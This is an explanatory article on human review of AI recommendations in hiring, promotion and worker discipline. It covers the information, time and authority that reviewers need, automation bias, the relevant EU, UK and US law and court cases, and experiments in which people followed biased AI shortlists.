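# Human review of AI recommendations in hiring, promotion and discipline: the information, time and authority a reviewer needs

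## What does it mean to review an AI recommendation about a worker?

Employers have long used tests and ratings to help decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, and many now buy software that does the rating. They name a recruiter, a line manager or someone in human resources as the reviewer, who checks the software's result and may change it. An AI recommendation is anything the software produces about an applicant or worker for the reviewer to act on, such as a score, a rank, a warning flag or a proposed decision. The law often treats a decision differently when a person had a real part in it, so it matters a good deal whether the reviewer could have changed the outcome or could only approve it.

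An OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers found that 90% of firms in the United States had at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, against an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. Tools that evaluate workers are rarer, at 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, 23% of firms had a tool that rewards good work and 14% had one that sanctions poor work. Not all of these tools are strictly AI, and some only apply a fixed rule. The distinction matters less to a reviewer than it might seem, because the reviewer has to decide whether to believe the result in either case.

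### What the software produces, and who sees it

In hiring, employers mostly use these tools before anyone has met the applicant. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes in *Key findings* a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 trainee places and puts every eligible applicant through an automated personality assessment. Such assessments usually produce a "fit score", which combines features of the applicant's answers using weights the employer has set. Some products turn the score into a colour. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the recruiting manager sees each candidate rated red, amber or green, along with a copy of the candidate's answers.

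Other products rank candidates. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, a model compares the text of a job advertisement with each CV and predicts how well they match. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes how the agency's recruiters see the best matches as a list, which they may work through or skip in favour of their own search of some 180,000 CVs. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns, however, that a system may reject an application below a set threshold before a recruiter can look at it.

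Promotion involves judging a person's performance in their current job and their potential in a job they have not yet done. *Promotion decisions and the adoption of explicit potential assessment* points out that performance ratings give limited information about potential when the new job needs other skills. The HR software company Rippling sells a tool that rates performance. According to Josh Bersin's *Can AI do performance reviews?* (2024), it rates an employee as on track, high-performing or in need of attention, ranks team members against one another, and gives the manager a written explanation. At the time, the tool looked only at the last 90 days of work, a short period on which to base a promotion. To assess potential, Workhuman markets a product that searches HR data and everyday workplace interactions for employees who already behave like senior leaders, and offers the results to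 those who make senior appointments.

Discipline usually starts with a flag. In Amazon's French warehouses, workers scan each item they handle. Supervisors could see a worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items in the past hour, and any interruption, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. More than ten minutes without a scan produced an indicator of idle time. Yet the scanners do not fully record some tasks, such as moving bins and training new staff, so a supervisor who sees only the indicator may not be able to tell whether a worker was idle or training a colleague.

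Uber's fraud-detection software flagged drivers for needless detours and for accepting trips they did not mean to complete, according to Euronext's *Exclusive Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*. For some deactivations, the flag went to a risk team. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a note on a Dutch court case, records that two members of the team had to agree before a driver lost the account. The Dutch regulator found that no one reviewed some temporary suspensions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, which worked on the case, reports a fine of nearly EUR 825 million, which Uber disputes.

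### Before, after and from above

A person can enter this process at three points, and employers sometimes offer one as though it were another.

Most people picture review as happening before the decision takes effect. The software makes a recommendation, the reviewer looks at the file, and nothing happens to the applicant or worker until the reviewer has decided. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as real-time oversight, in which a person can halt, change or override a single output before it does harm.

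Review on appeal happens after someone has lost the job, the promotion or the account and asks a person to reconsider. According to the ICO's *Introduction* to its recruitment report, the safeguards around automated decisions in UK law have included a right to obtain human intervention and to contest the result. An appeal can reverse one person's outcome, but it helps only those who know that software judged them and who object. It may also come too late to undo the damage. A driver whose account Uber has blocked earns nothing from the app while waiting, and the employer may have filled the post by the time a rejected applicant wins an appeal.

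In oversight of the system as a whole, someone checks whether scores drift over time, or whether one group fares worse than another across thousands of files, and has the model retrained or withdrawn if needed. Gaube and colleagues distinguish systemic oversight, which redesigns or recalibrates the system, from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Both can find faults that no reviewer of single files would notice, such as a small but steady bias. But neither changes the result for a person who has already been scored wrongly, unless someone also reopens the old files. The ICO applies the same reasoning to the managers and psychologists who help configure a scoring tool. Because they do this work long before any real candidate appears, it does not count as human involvement in a candidate's rejection.

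Only the first two kinds of review, then, can change one person's result, and only the first can do so before that person suffers the consequences. Its failures are also the hardest to notice. In the ICO's case study, a manager is told to review every score, but reads the green candidates with care, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. In the ICO's view, the green candidates had a human decision and the red ones did not, although the same manager handled both. An organisation chart therefore cannot show whether review took place, because that can differ from one decision to the next.

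### Overriding, rubber-stamping and two opposite mistakes

An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the AI recommendation. Rubber-stamping is approving a recommendation without considering whether it is right. A reviewer who studies a file and concludes that the software was right is not rubber-stamping. A second person's signature does not prove that anyone considered the recommendation. In 2021 a Dutch court accepted that Uber's two-person rule amounted to human intervention. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed two years later and held that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to the summary in Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

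Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. It differs from rubber-stamping in that the reviewer may be trying hard, but the score influences how they read the file. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject automated advice even when following it would give better results. A reviewer can have either bias, and an employer who corrects one by urging reviewers to, for example, question the machine may well cause the other. Finding out how often reviewers defer to bad advice in practice requires experiments.

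Telling good review from bad requires two separate measures. Suppose software recommends "advance" or "reject" for each of 100 applicants, and 10 of the recommendations are wrong. The hit rate is the share of those 10 that the reviewer overrules. The false-override rate is the share of the 90 correct recommendations that the reviewer overrules. The overall override rate counts both kinds of override together. The three hypothetical reviewers below each check the same 100 files.

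| Reviewer | Wrong ones overruled (of 10) | Correct ones overruled (of 90) | Hit rate | False-override rate | Override rate | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| Careful | 7 | 5 | 70% | 5.6% | 12% | 8 |
| Contrary | 1 | 11 | 10% | 12.2% | 12% | 20 |

The careful and the contrary reviewer have the same override rate. The first leaves fewer mistakes than the software made and the second leaves twice as many, having done no better than someone who picked 12 files out of a hat. The arithmetic is also harsher than it looks. Because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one, a reviewer reduces the number of mistakes only if the hit rate is more than nine times the false-override rate. The careful reviewer, with 70% against 5.6%, clears that bar by less than one would guess. (All this counts every mistake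 as equally bad. An employer who thinks it worse to turn away a good applicant than to interview a weak one would weigh them differently.)

Outside an invented example, an employer has no list of the wrong recommendations, partly because it seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. One way around this is to use seeded cases, which are test files with a known wrong recommendation that the employer mixes in with the reviewer's real files.

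### What a reviewer must have

The rates measure how well review went, but they don't show why the careful reviewer could catch seven errors and the contrary one only one. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of the preconditions for effective oversight. They start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and reason that a person can reliably avert a risk only if four conditions hold: some available action would avert it, the person knows which action to take and when, the person is able to take it, and the person wants to.

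Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. For a tool that assesses university applications, it might be enough that the reviewer can overwrite or disregard the output and report problems to the supplier. A reviewer who has only a "pseudo-option" lacks this power, for example when a stop button does not work or the organisation ignores the reviewer's interventions by default.

Epistemic access means having sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would lead to.

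Self-control means that the reviewer can choose any of the available options and carry it out. Exhaustion destroys this ability, and so does work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

Fitting intentions are those that suit the role. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and overwrites the high rankings of applicants of colour. This person may have ample power, knowledge and self-control, but lacks fitting intentions. A milder case is an HR manager who must both guard against unfair scores and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict when the only way to correct an unfair score is to invite someone who looks weaker on paper.

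Effective oversight needs all four, though each comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough. They add that the first three together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an employer who withholds any of the three from a reviewer cannot fairly blame the reviewer for the result.

The weakness of the scheme is that "sufficient" and "fitting" are vague. Sterz and colleagues say this is intentional, because different settings need different amounts. That is reasonable in a philosophical account, but an inspector cannot measure epistemic access in an HR department. Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) offers seven criteria that are cruder and easier to check. They are signs of "quasi-automation", in which a human rubber-stamps an otherwise fully automatic process. Wagner found it in self-driving cars, in social media moderation, and at borders,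 where software picks out passengers for police to search and a guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. He described it to a Canadian parliamentary committee as an automated process that somebody looks over for three to five seconds (openparliament.ca).

| Criterion in Wagner | Sign of quasi-automation | Nearest condition in Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
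| Time | Little time for each case | Epistemic access; in extreme cases causal power |
| Qualification | Reviewer lacks the skills for the task | Epistemic access |
| Liability | Reviewer bears heavy legal blame for failures | None; responsibility follows from the first three conditions |
| Support | Little help with draining work | Self-control |
| Adaption | Reviewer must adapt to the system, not the system to the reviewer | Causal power and epistemic access |
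| Information | Reviewer cannot see all the relevant facts | Epistemic access |
| Agency | Reviewer lacks authority to change the result, or hardly ever does so | Causal power |

Sterz and colleagues describe the reviewer, while Wagner describes the arrangement around the reviewer, which is why his account has nothing that matches fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues allow that accountability can make a reviewer more attentive, but they also see that a reviewer who must file a report after every override, and who doubts that the explanation will satisfy anyone, may let a bad output stand. Wagner is more suspicious of liability, because he thinks that placing a heavy share of it on a person with little control suggests that the organisation keeps the person there to take the blame.

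Wagner's last criterion is that a reviewer who very rarely disagrees with the machine probably lacks real agency. That is a sensible warning sign if 10 in every 100 recommendations are wrong, but if the software errs once in 1,000 files, even a perfect reviewer will hardly ever disagree. Rare overrides are therefore a reason to check the reviewer's hit rate.

### Information, time and authority

The two lists reduce to three things that an employer can supply or withhold. The first is information, which covers epistemic access and Wagner's criteria of information and qualification, since a file is of no use to someone who cannot interpret it. The second is time. Wagner puts it at the top of his list, while Sterz and colleagues treat a lack of it as undermining the other conditions. Wagner's ordering seems better for the workplace. A recruiter who spent ten minutes on each of 10,000 applications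 would need more than 1,600 hours, close to a working year, however good the dashboard was. Self-control also belongs under time, because attention runs out over a long shift. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, identify much the same two needs through critics' objections that human overseers rely too heavily on the system, have too little time and know too little to challenge it.

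The third thing a reviewer needs is authority, which takes more than a working "reject" button. It includes causal power and agency in the formal sense, but it also depends on what happens to reviewers who use them. They may have to write a report, miss a target, or be blamed if the applicant they rescued turns out badly. Few reviewers want to harm applicants, but many would rather not have to explain their decisions. In an ordinary office, most of what Sterz and colleagues classify as intentions is a response to pressures like these.

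More information, time and authority would only make the racist admissions officer more effective at discriminating. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with ill intentions, but expresses hope that more motivating work will make good intentions more likely. An employer would have to detect such a reviewer by comparing false-override rates between groups of applicants.

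## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

Data protection law restricts decisions that software takes alone, so an employer who can point to a human reviewer avoids the restriction. This gives employers a reason to describe a weak review as a strong one. The EU AI Act and the EU's directive on platform work go further by requiring organisations to appoint people to oversee their systems and listing what those people must be able to do.

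### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An employer who relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A reviewer can be involved before the decision, which keeps it outside Article 22, or afterwards, as a safeguard for a decision made by software.

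The article does not describe the reviewer, but the EU's data protection regulators tried to do so in guidelines they revised in 2018. They say that oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that whoever oversees the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and should consider all the relevant data. When a decision is reviewed after it has been made, they expect a thorough assessment that includes any information the affected person has added. In their view, an employer who routinely applies automated profiles without anyone having actual influence on the result is still making solely automated decisions.

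"All the relevant data" is a demanding standard. Read literally, it would require an Amazon warehouse supervisor to look beyond the scan data and find out what the worker was doing before issuing a warning for idle time. The guidelines don't specify how long that should take.

The penalties can be heavy. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch regulator based its fine on Article 22 and on the duty to inform people about such decisions, after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair, said that a person should have reviewed the decisions first, as Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports. Uber has appealed. The regulator found these deactivations fully automated, so even if the fine stands, it will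 not settle how good a reviewer has to be. (The Dutch judgments on Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing firm, come closer to that.)

More guidance may come from enforcement in recruitment. In November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national regulators, announced that its coordinated enforcement action for 2027 would deal with automated decisions in hiring. Regulators that choose to join will examine candidate screening tools and check whether employers respect the right in Article 22 and applicants' right of access to their data.

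Article 22 itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under its version of Article 22, an employer could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states seem to have had doubts too, since the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, apparently removed the change to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the removal. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating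 stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 applies until they end.

### When a score decides the case

An employer's reviewer may have full authority but nearly always follow the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar arrangement in a loan case, the SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023.

The Court of Justice has held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. A German bank had refused a woman credit after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. When she asked SCHUFA to explain, it replied that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses a consumer loan in almost every case where the score is too low. The Court of Justice reasoned that if calculating the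 score did not count as a decision, people could not get an explanation, because the agency would not owe them one and the bank would not know how the agency had arrived at the score.

Companies that sell fit scores to employers are in much the same position as SCHUFA. If recruiters reject nearly everyone below a certain score, an applicant could argue that the vendor's software made the decision, even if a recruiter entered it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, take the SCHUFA judgment to mean that a decision can count as automated even when the responsible person has both formal and substantive power to decide differently.

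The Court did not define "draws strongly", and the phrase could also describe good review, since a conscientious reviewer's decisions will mostly match an accurate score, as the bank's did. The bank's refusals matched the score because the score was, in effect, the reason for them. An employer who wants to show that the score was not the reason for its decisions would need evidence of what reviewers looked at and why they agreed with it.

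### The United Kingdom

SCHUFA does not bind British courts because it was decided after the UK left the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

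Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Employers can now lawfully make most job decisions this way if they tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. An employer can therefore choose between a meaningful human review of every candidate before the decision and an automated decision with a route of appeal. In principle, this gives employers less reason to pretend that a human reviewed the decision, but it also means that applicants may have no contact with a human until after they are rejected.

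The same Act sets a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence them. The manager in the ICO's case study, who glanced at the red candidates and rejected them, had that opportunity for each one. The test for employers requires someone to have been involved, so the opportunity alone is not enough.

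Parliament did not define "meaningful" human involvement, but decision-makers assessing it must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Under Article 22D, a minister may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying that particular cases do or do not involve a human meaningfully. A minister could use this power to rule out reviews below some minimum length, or to declare a fairly cursory check sufficient.

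For now the fullest account of what the reviewer must do is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
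- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

The ICO expects human review of every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The review must come before the employer applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it, and the employer should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved. The ICO also warns that profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result.

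One of the ICO's examples shows how much the fifth item on its list matters. A clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But a manager who reads only the clocking-in data will learn that the employee was late, which the system had already flagged, and may miss that the employee had permission to start later. The EU guidelines, which refer to "all the relevant data", fit this case better than a duty to consider the data behind the recommendation. The ICO says its list is not exhaustive, and its recruitment report describes a recruiter who has CVs as well as scores and interview responses, which is closer to what such a reviewer needs.

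The guidance still appears to be a draft. The ICO published it on 31 March 2026, and Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* gives 29 May as the end of the consultation. The law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, before a statutory code of practice. In October the ICO was still gathering evidence for that code (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*), and in mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its products on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The code will carry more weight than the guidance because the ICO takes a statutory code into account when it enforces the law.

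### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies most software for hiring, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers as high-risk. It divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it (here, the employer).

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider may build oversight measures into the product or identify measures for the employer to put in place. Either way, the system has to reach the employer in a form that enables the reviewer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

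- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

This covers information and formal authority more fully than Article 22 of the GDPR does. A vendor would have trouble complying if its dashboard showed a red label without explaining it, or if its software locked rejections once it issued them.

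Article 26(2) requires employers, as deployers, to choose overseers with enough competence, training and authority for the task, and to support them. The article does not list what support includes, but it would be natural to read it as including enough time, since a trained reviewer who must clear 400 files in a morning lacks the support the job needs. However, Article 26(3) leaves employers free to organise their own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures, and an employer would no doubt cite it in a dispute over workloads.

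Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the part of the Digital Omnibus that deals with AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer that buys a scoring tool in 2027 and does not substantially modify it may therefore avoid the new duties for years, though data protection law will still apply.

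Article 2(11) of the AI Act already allows member states to keep or introduce laws that protect workers better than the Act does where employers use AI, and to allow collective agreements that do the same (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A union could, for example, negotiate a limit on how many files a reviewer handles in a day.

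### Who has to counter automation bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find the choice odd because automation bias is the only bias the Act names, although reviewers surely have others, and because psychologists had documented it in aviation long before anyone worried about hiring software. The main difficulty is that Article 14 puts the duty on the provider, who controls only some of the causes of the bias.

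Psychologists have linked automation bias to the design of the interface and how it presents information, as well as to tiredness, training, workload, task complexity, the social environment and whether reviewers must answer for their decisions. A software company can redesign a screen and write a warning into the manual, but it cannot give a recruiter in another company fewer files. The employer can, but Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias.

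Laux and Ruschemeier try to close the gap by reading the two articles together. They argue that if the bias is serious enough for the legislator to name, the competence, training and support that employers must provide should include whatever reviewers need to become aware of it, so far as the employer controls its causes. They call this interpretation possible and plausible. It is also sensible, but no court has to accept it, and the drafters could easily have repeated the term in Article 26 if they had wanted to.

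Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. A provider could treat the duty as met once it has told reviewers that people tend to trust machines too much. Laux and Ruschemeier object that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a warning nobody acts on should not count. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Some remedies, such as a smaller workload, may reduce a reviewer's bias without making the reviewer more aware of it.

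They also see a danger in pushing reviewers too hard to disagree with the system. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, so a provider worried about a fine has a reason to design software that encourages disagreement. The extra mistakes would harm the employer and applicants whom the system had rightly recommended. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislator may have accepted this, preferring some human error to a shift of power to machines. In terms of the three hypothetical reviewers, the Act addresses a low hit rate but not a high false-override rate.

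Proving a breach would be hard. One bad decision seldom shows that a reviewer was biased, since a careful person can also get a case wrong. An investigator would need to examine many decisions, and re-creating the review as an experiment would probably cost too much for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers had learned about automation bias and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. No article sets a minimum review time, but a log showing that someone approved 60 rejections in three minutes would count against the employer.

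The right decision is also often unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a vendor promises that its tool will select minority groups at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaches the vendor's standard, but one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer might reasonably consider so small a difference fair. The reviewer also has to apply EU discrimination law, under which judges have relied more on context than on fixed percentages. If the employer, the vendor and a court can disagree about the correct answer, it is hard to say that the reviewer deferred to a wrong one.

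An employer who complies with the AI Act may still breach the GDPR. The AI Act regulates how the provider designs the system and how the employer organises oversight, but since SCHUFA, whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on how strongly the score influenced the decision. The employer could therefore breach the GDPR if a trained reviewer who understands automation bias and can stop the system follows the score anyway.

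### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) has the most protective rules on reviewers of any considered here, but it covers only people who work through digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing drivers and couriers.

Article 10 of the EU Platform Work Directive requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee the effects of individual decisions that automated systems take or support. These staff must have the competence, training and authority for the role, including the authority to override automated decisions. The AI Act also gives reviewers the power to disagree, but it does not settle whether an employer may retaliate against them for doing so. Article 10 tries to address this by protecting reviewers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions. It also requires a human to make any decision to restrict,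 suspend or terminate a worker's account, so a platform cannot suspend an account automatically and offer an appeal later.

Under Article 11, the platform must give workers access to a contact person who can discuss the facts and reasons behind a decision, and who has the competence, training and authority to do so. The platform must give the worker written reasons for a suspension or termination no later than the day it takes effect. The worker may then ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise and substantiated reply within two weeks of receiving the request.

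The two-week limit caps how long a worker waits, but it doesn't ensure that the reviewer has enough time for each case, because the reviewer may have one case or a thousand to finish in that time. The requirement for "sufficient human resources" is more useful, because a platform with too few reviewers for its caseload has arguably broken it even if each reviewer is competent. But the rule doesn't specify how many reviewers are sufficient, and it applies to the oversight function as a whole.

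Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Private parties generally cannot rely on a directive against each other until national law implements it, so if a platform dismisses a reviewer for overriding the software, the reviewer's protection depends on what the country has enacted. In a state that has missed the deadline, the reviewer may have little protection beyond ordinary employment law.

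### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22, and the states and cities that have legislated treat the reviewer very differently.

California comes closest to defining what counts as real human review. In 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted regulations on technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. They cover significant decisions such as hiring, promotion, suspension and dismissal, and businesses that already use such technology for these decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. Technology substantially replaces a human if a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have authority to make or change the decision based on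 that analysis.

Like the EU guidelines, the second condition covers information beyond the data the software used. It also requires the reviewer to have actually done the analysis. A manager who has system access, training and full authority but never opens the file has not analysed anything, so the regulations still apply to the business. The agency set no minimum time, but beyond some speed a reviewer cannot believably claim to have analysed an application.

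New York City's Local Law 144 sets no standard for human reviewers. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law applies only if the tool's output substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision-making. The city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions that people reached from other factors.

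This makes a nominal reviewer very useful to the employer. Suppose a company's written policy tells recruiters to give equal weight to the score, the CV and the covering letter. On paper the score does not outweigh the other two, so the company may conclude that it needs no audit and owes candidates no notice. If recruiters reject low-scoring candidates without reading their applications, the company is relying on the score alone for those candidates, and the law applies. But the company is the first to judge whether the law applies to it, and a rejected candidate who received no notice is unlikely to know that the company used a tool they could complain about.

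Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, avoided this problem. In its original form, the Act applied to any AI system that was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, including one about employment. A system could qualify merely by assisting a decision and being capable of altering its outcome, so adding a human reviewer would not have taken a tool outside the law. A person who received an adverse decision would be able to appeal, with human review "if technically feasible", but the Act did not specify what the reviewer should know or be able to do. In 2025 the legislature postponed the Act's start to 30 June 2026, amid proposals to replace it, so an employer in Colorado needs to check which text is in force.

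### How seldom the law mentions time

Most of these rules address the reviewer's power, and several address competence and information. None sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of files per reviewer. This is understandable, since a clear case of fraud may take two minutes and a disputed promotion two days, and a reviewer could meet a fixed minimum by leaving the file open on the screen without reading it. Still, the omission lets an employer grant a reviewer full authority and good information in writing, then set a daily quota that leaves no time to use either. To challenge the quota, a worker would have to rely on words in the rules such as "thorough", "analyse", "support" or "meaningful".

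| Rule | Information | Competence | Power | Time for the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Right to "human intervention" after some automated decisions | Not mentioned |
| EU regulators' guidelines on Article 22 | All the relevant data | Competence to change the decision | Authority to change the decision | No amount; "thorough" assessment on appeal |
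| SCHUFA judgment | Not addressed | Not addressed | A final say may not help if the decision draws strongly on the score | Not addressed |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Not specified | Not specified | "Meaningful" involvement, which ministers may define | Not mentioned |
| ICO draft guidance | Data and factors behind the decision | Training and qualifications to understand the system | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Before the decision takes effect; no amount |
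| EU AI Act, Article 14 (provider) | System's capacities, limits and output | Awareness of automation bias | Disregard, override, reverse or stop | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) (employer) | Not mentioned | Necessary competence and training | Necessary authority | Not mentioned, unless "support" includes it |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | Facts and reasons, for the contact person | Necessary competence and training | Authority to override; protection from dismissal and discipline | "Sufficient human resources"; reply to the worker within two weeks |
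| California privacy regulations | Output and other relevant information | Ability to interpret and use the output | Authority to make or change the decision | Not mentioned |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Colorado, 2024 Act as first passed | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Human review on appeal, if technically feasible | Not mentioned |

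## Do reviewers follow AI recommendations that are wrong or biased?

Laws that rely on a human reviewer assume that the reviewer will notice at least some of the software's mistakes. Researchers can test this more easily than employers can, because they invent the applicants and know which recommendations are bad. They have tested members of the public, students and people who hire for a living, and the results seem to contradict each other. In one experiment, participants reproduced the racial bias of a simulated AI almost exactly. In another, HR and banking professionals picked the applicant with the better AI grade only slightly more often than chance.

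### Equal candidates and a biased shortlist

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 528 US adults through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants screened CVs for eight well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and eight badly paid ones, such as housekeeper and usher. For each job, they saw a short description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, with names and student societies that signalled their race. An earlier group of volunteers had rated these four candidates' work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so that the researchers could spot inattentive participants.

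Each participant did this four times, first without an AI recommendation and then, in random order, with recommendations from a neutral system, a moderately biased one and a severely biased one. Wilson and colleagues simulated all three systems so they could control exactly how biased the advice was. The neutral system recommended one candidate from each group, while the severely biased system recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The moderately biased system used the rates at which three real language models had preferred white candidates, or reversed those rates to favour the other group.

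Participants had to choose three people from two equal pairs, so one group always got two of the three interviews. The table gives the percentage of cases in which that group was white. The participants' figures are estimates from a statistical model.

| AI recommendation | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: participants | Badly paid jobs: AI | Badly paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
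| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

The 90% figure that journalists reported comes from the results for severe bias in well-paid jobs. When the system recommended both white candidates, participants gave white men two of the three interviews about 90% of the time, and they followed severe bias in the other direction about as often. This does not mean that 90% of people obey an AI, or that reviewers accept 90% of wrong recommendations. Someone who ignored the system would still have matched it about half the time, so the advice changed roughly 40 of every 100 choices. The headline of Norton's *Recruiters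 Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (2026) wrongly attributes this very large effect to recruiters. The participants were members of the public, who most often reported having a small amount of experience hiring and managing people.

When the bias was moderate, the participants' choices did not differ significantly from the system's. This result is in some ways more worrying, because the researchers had measured that amount of bias in real models.

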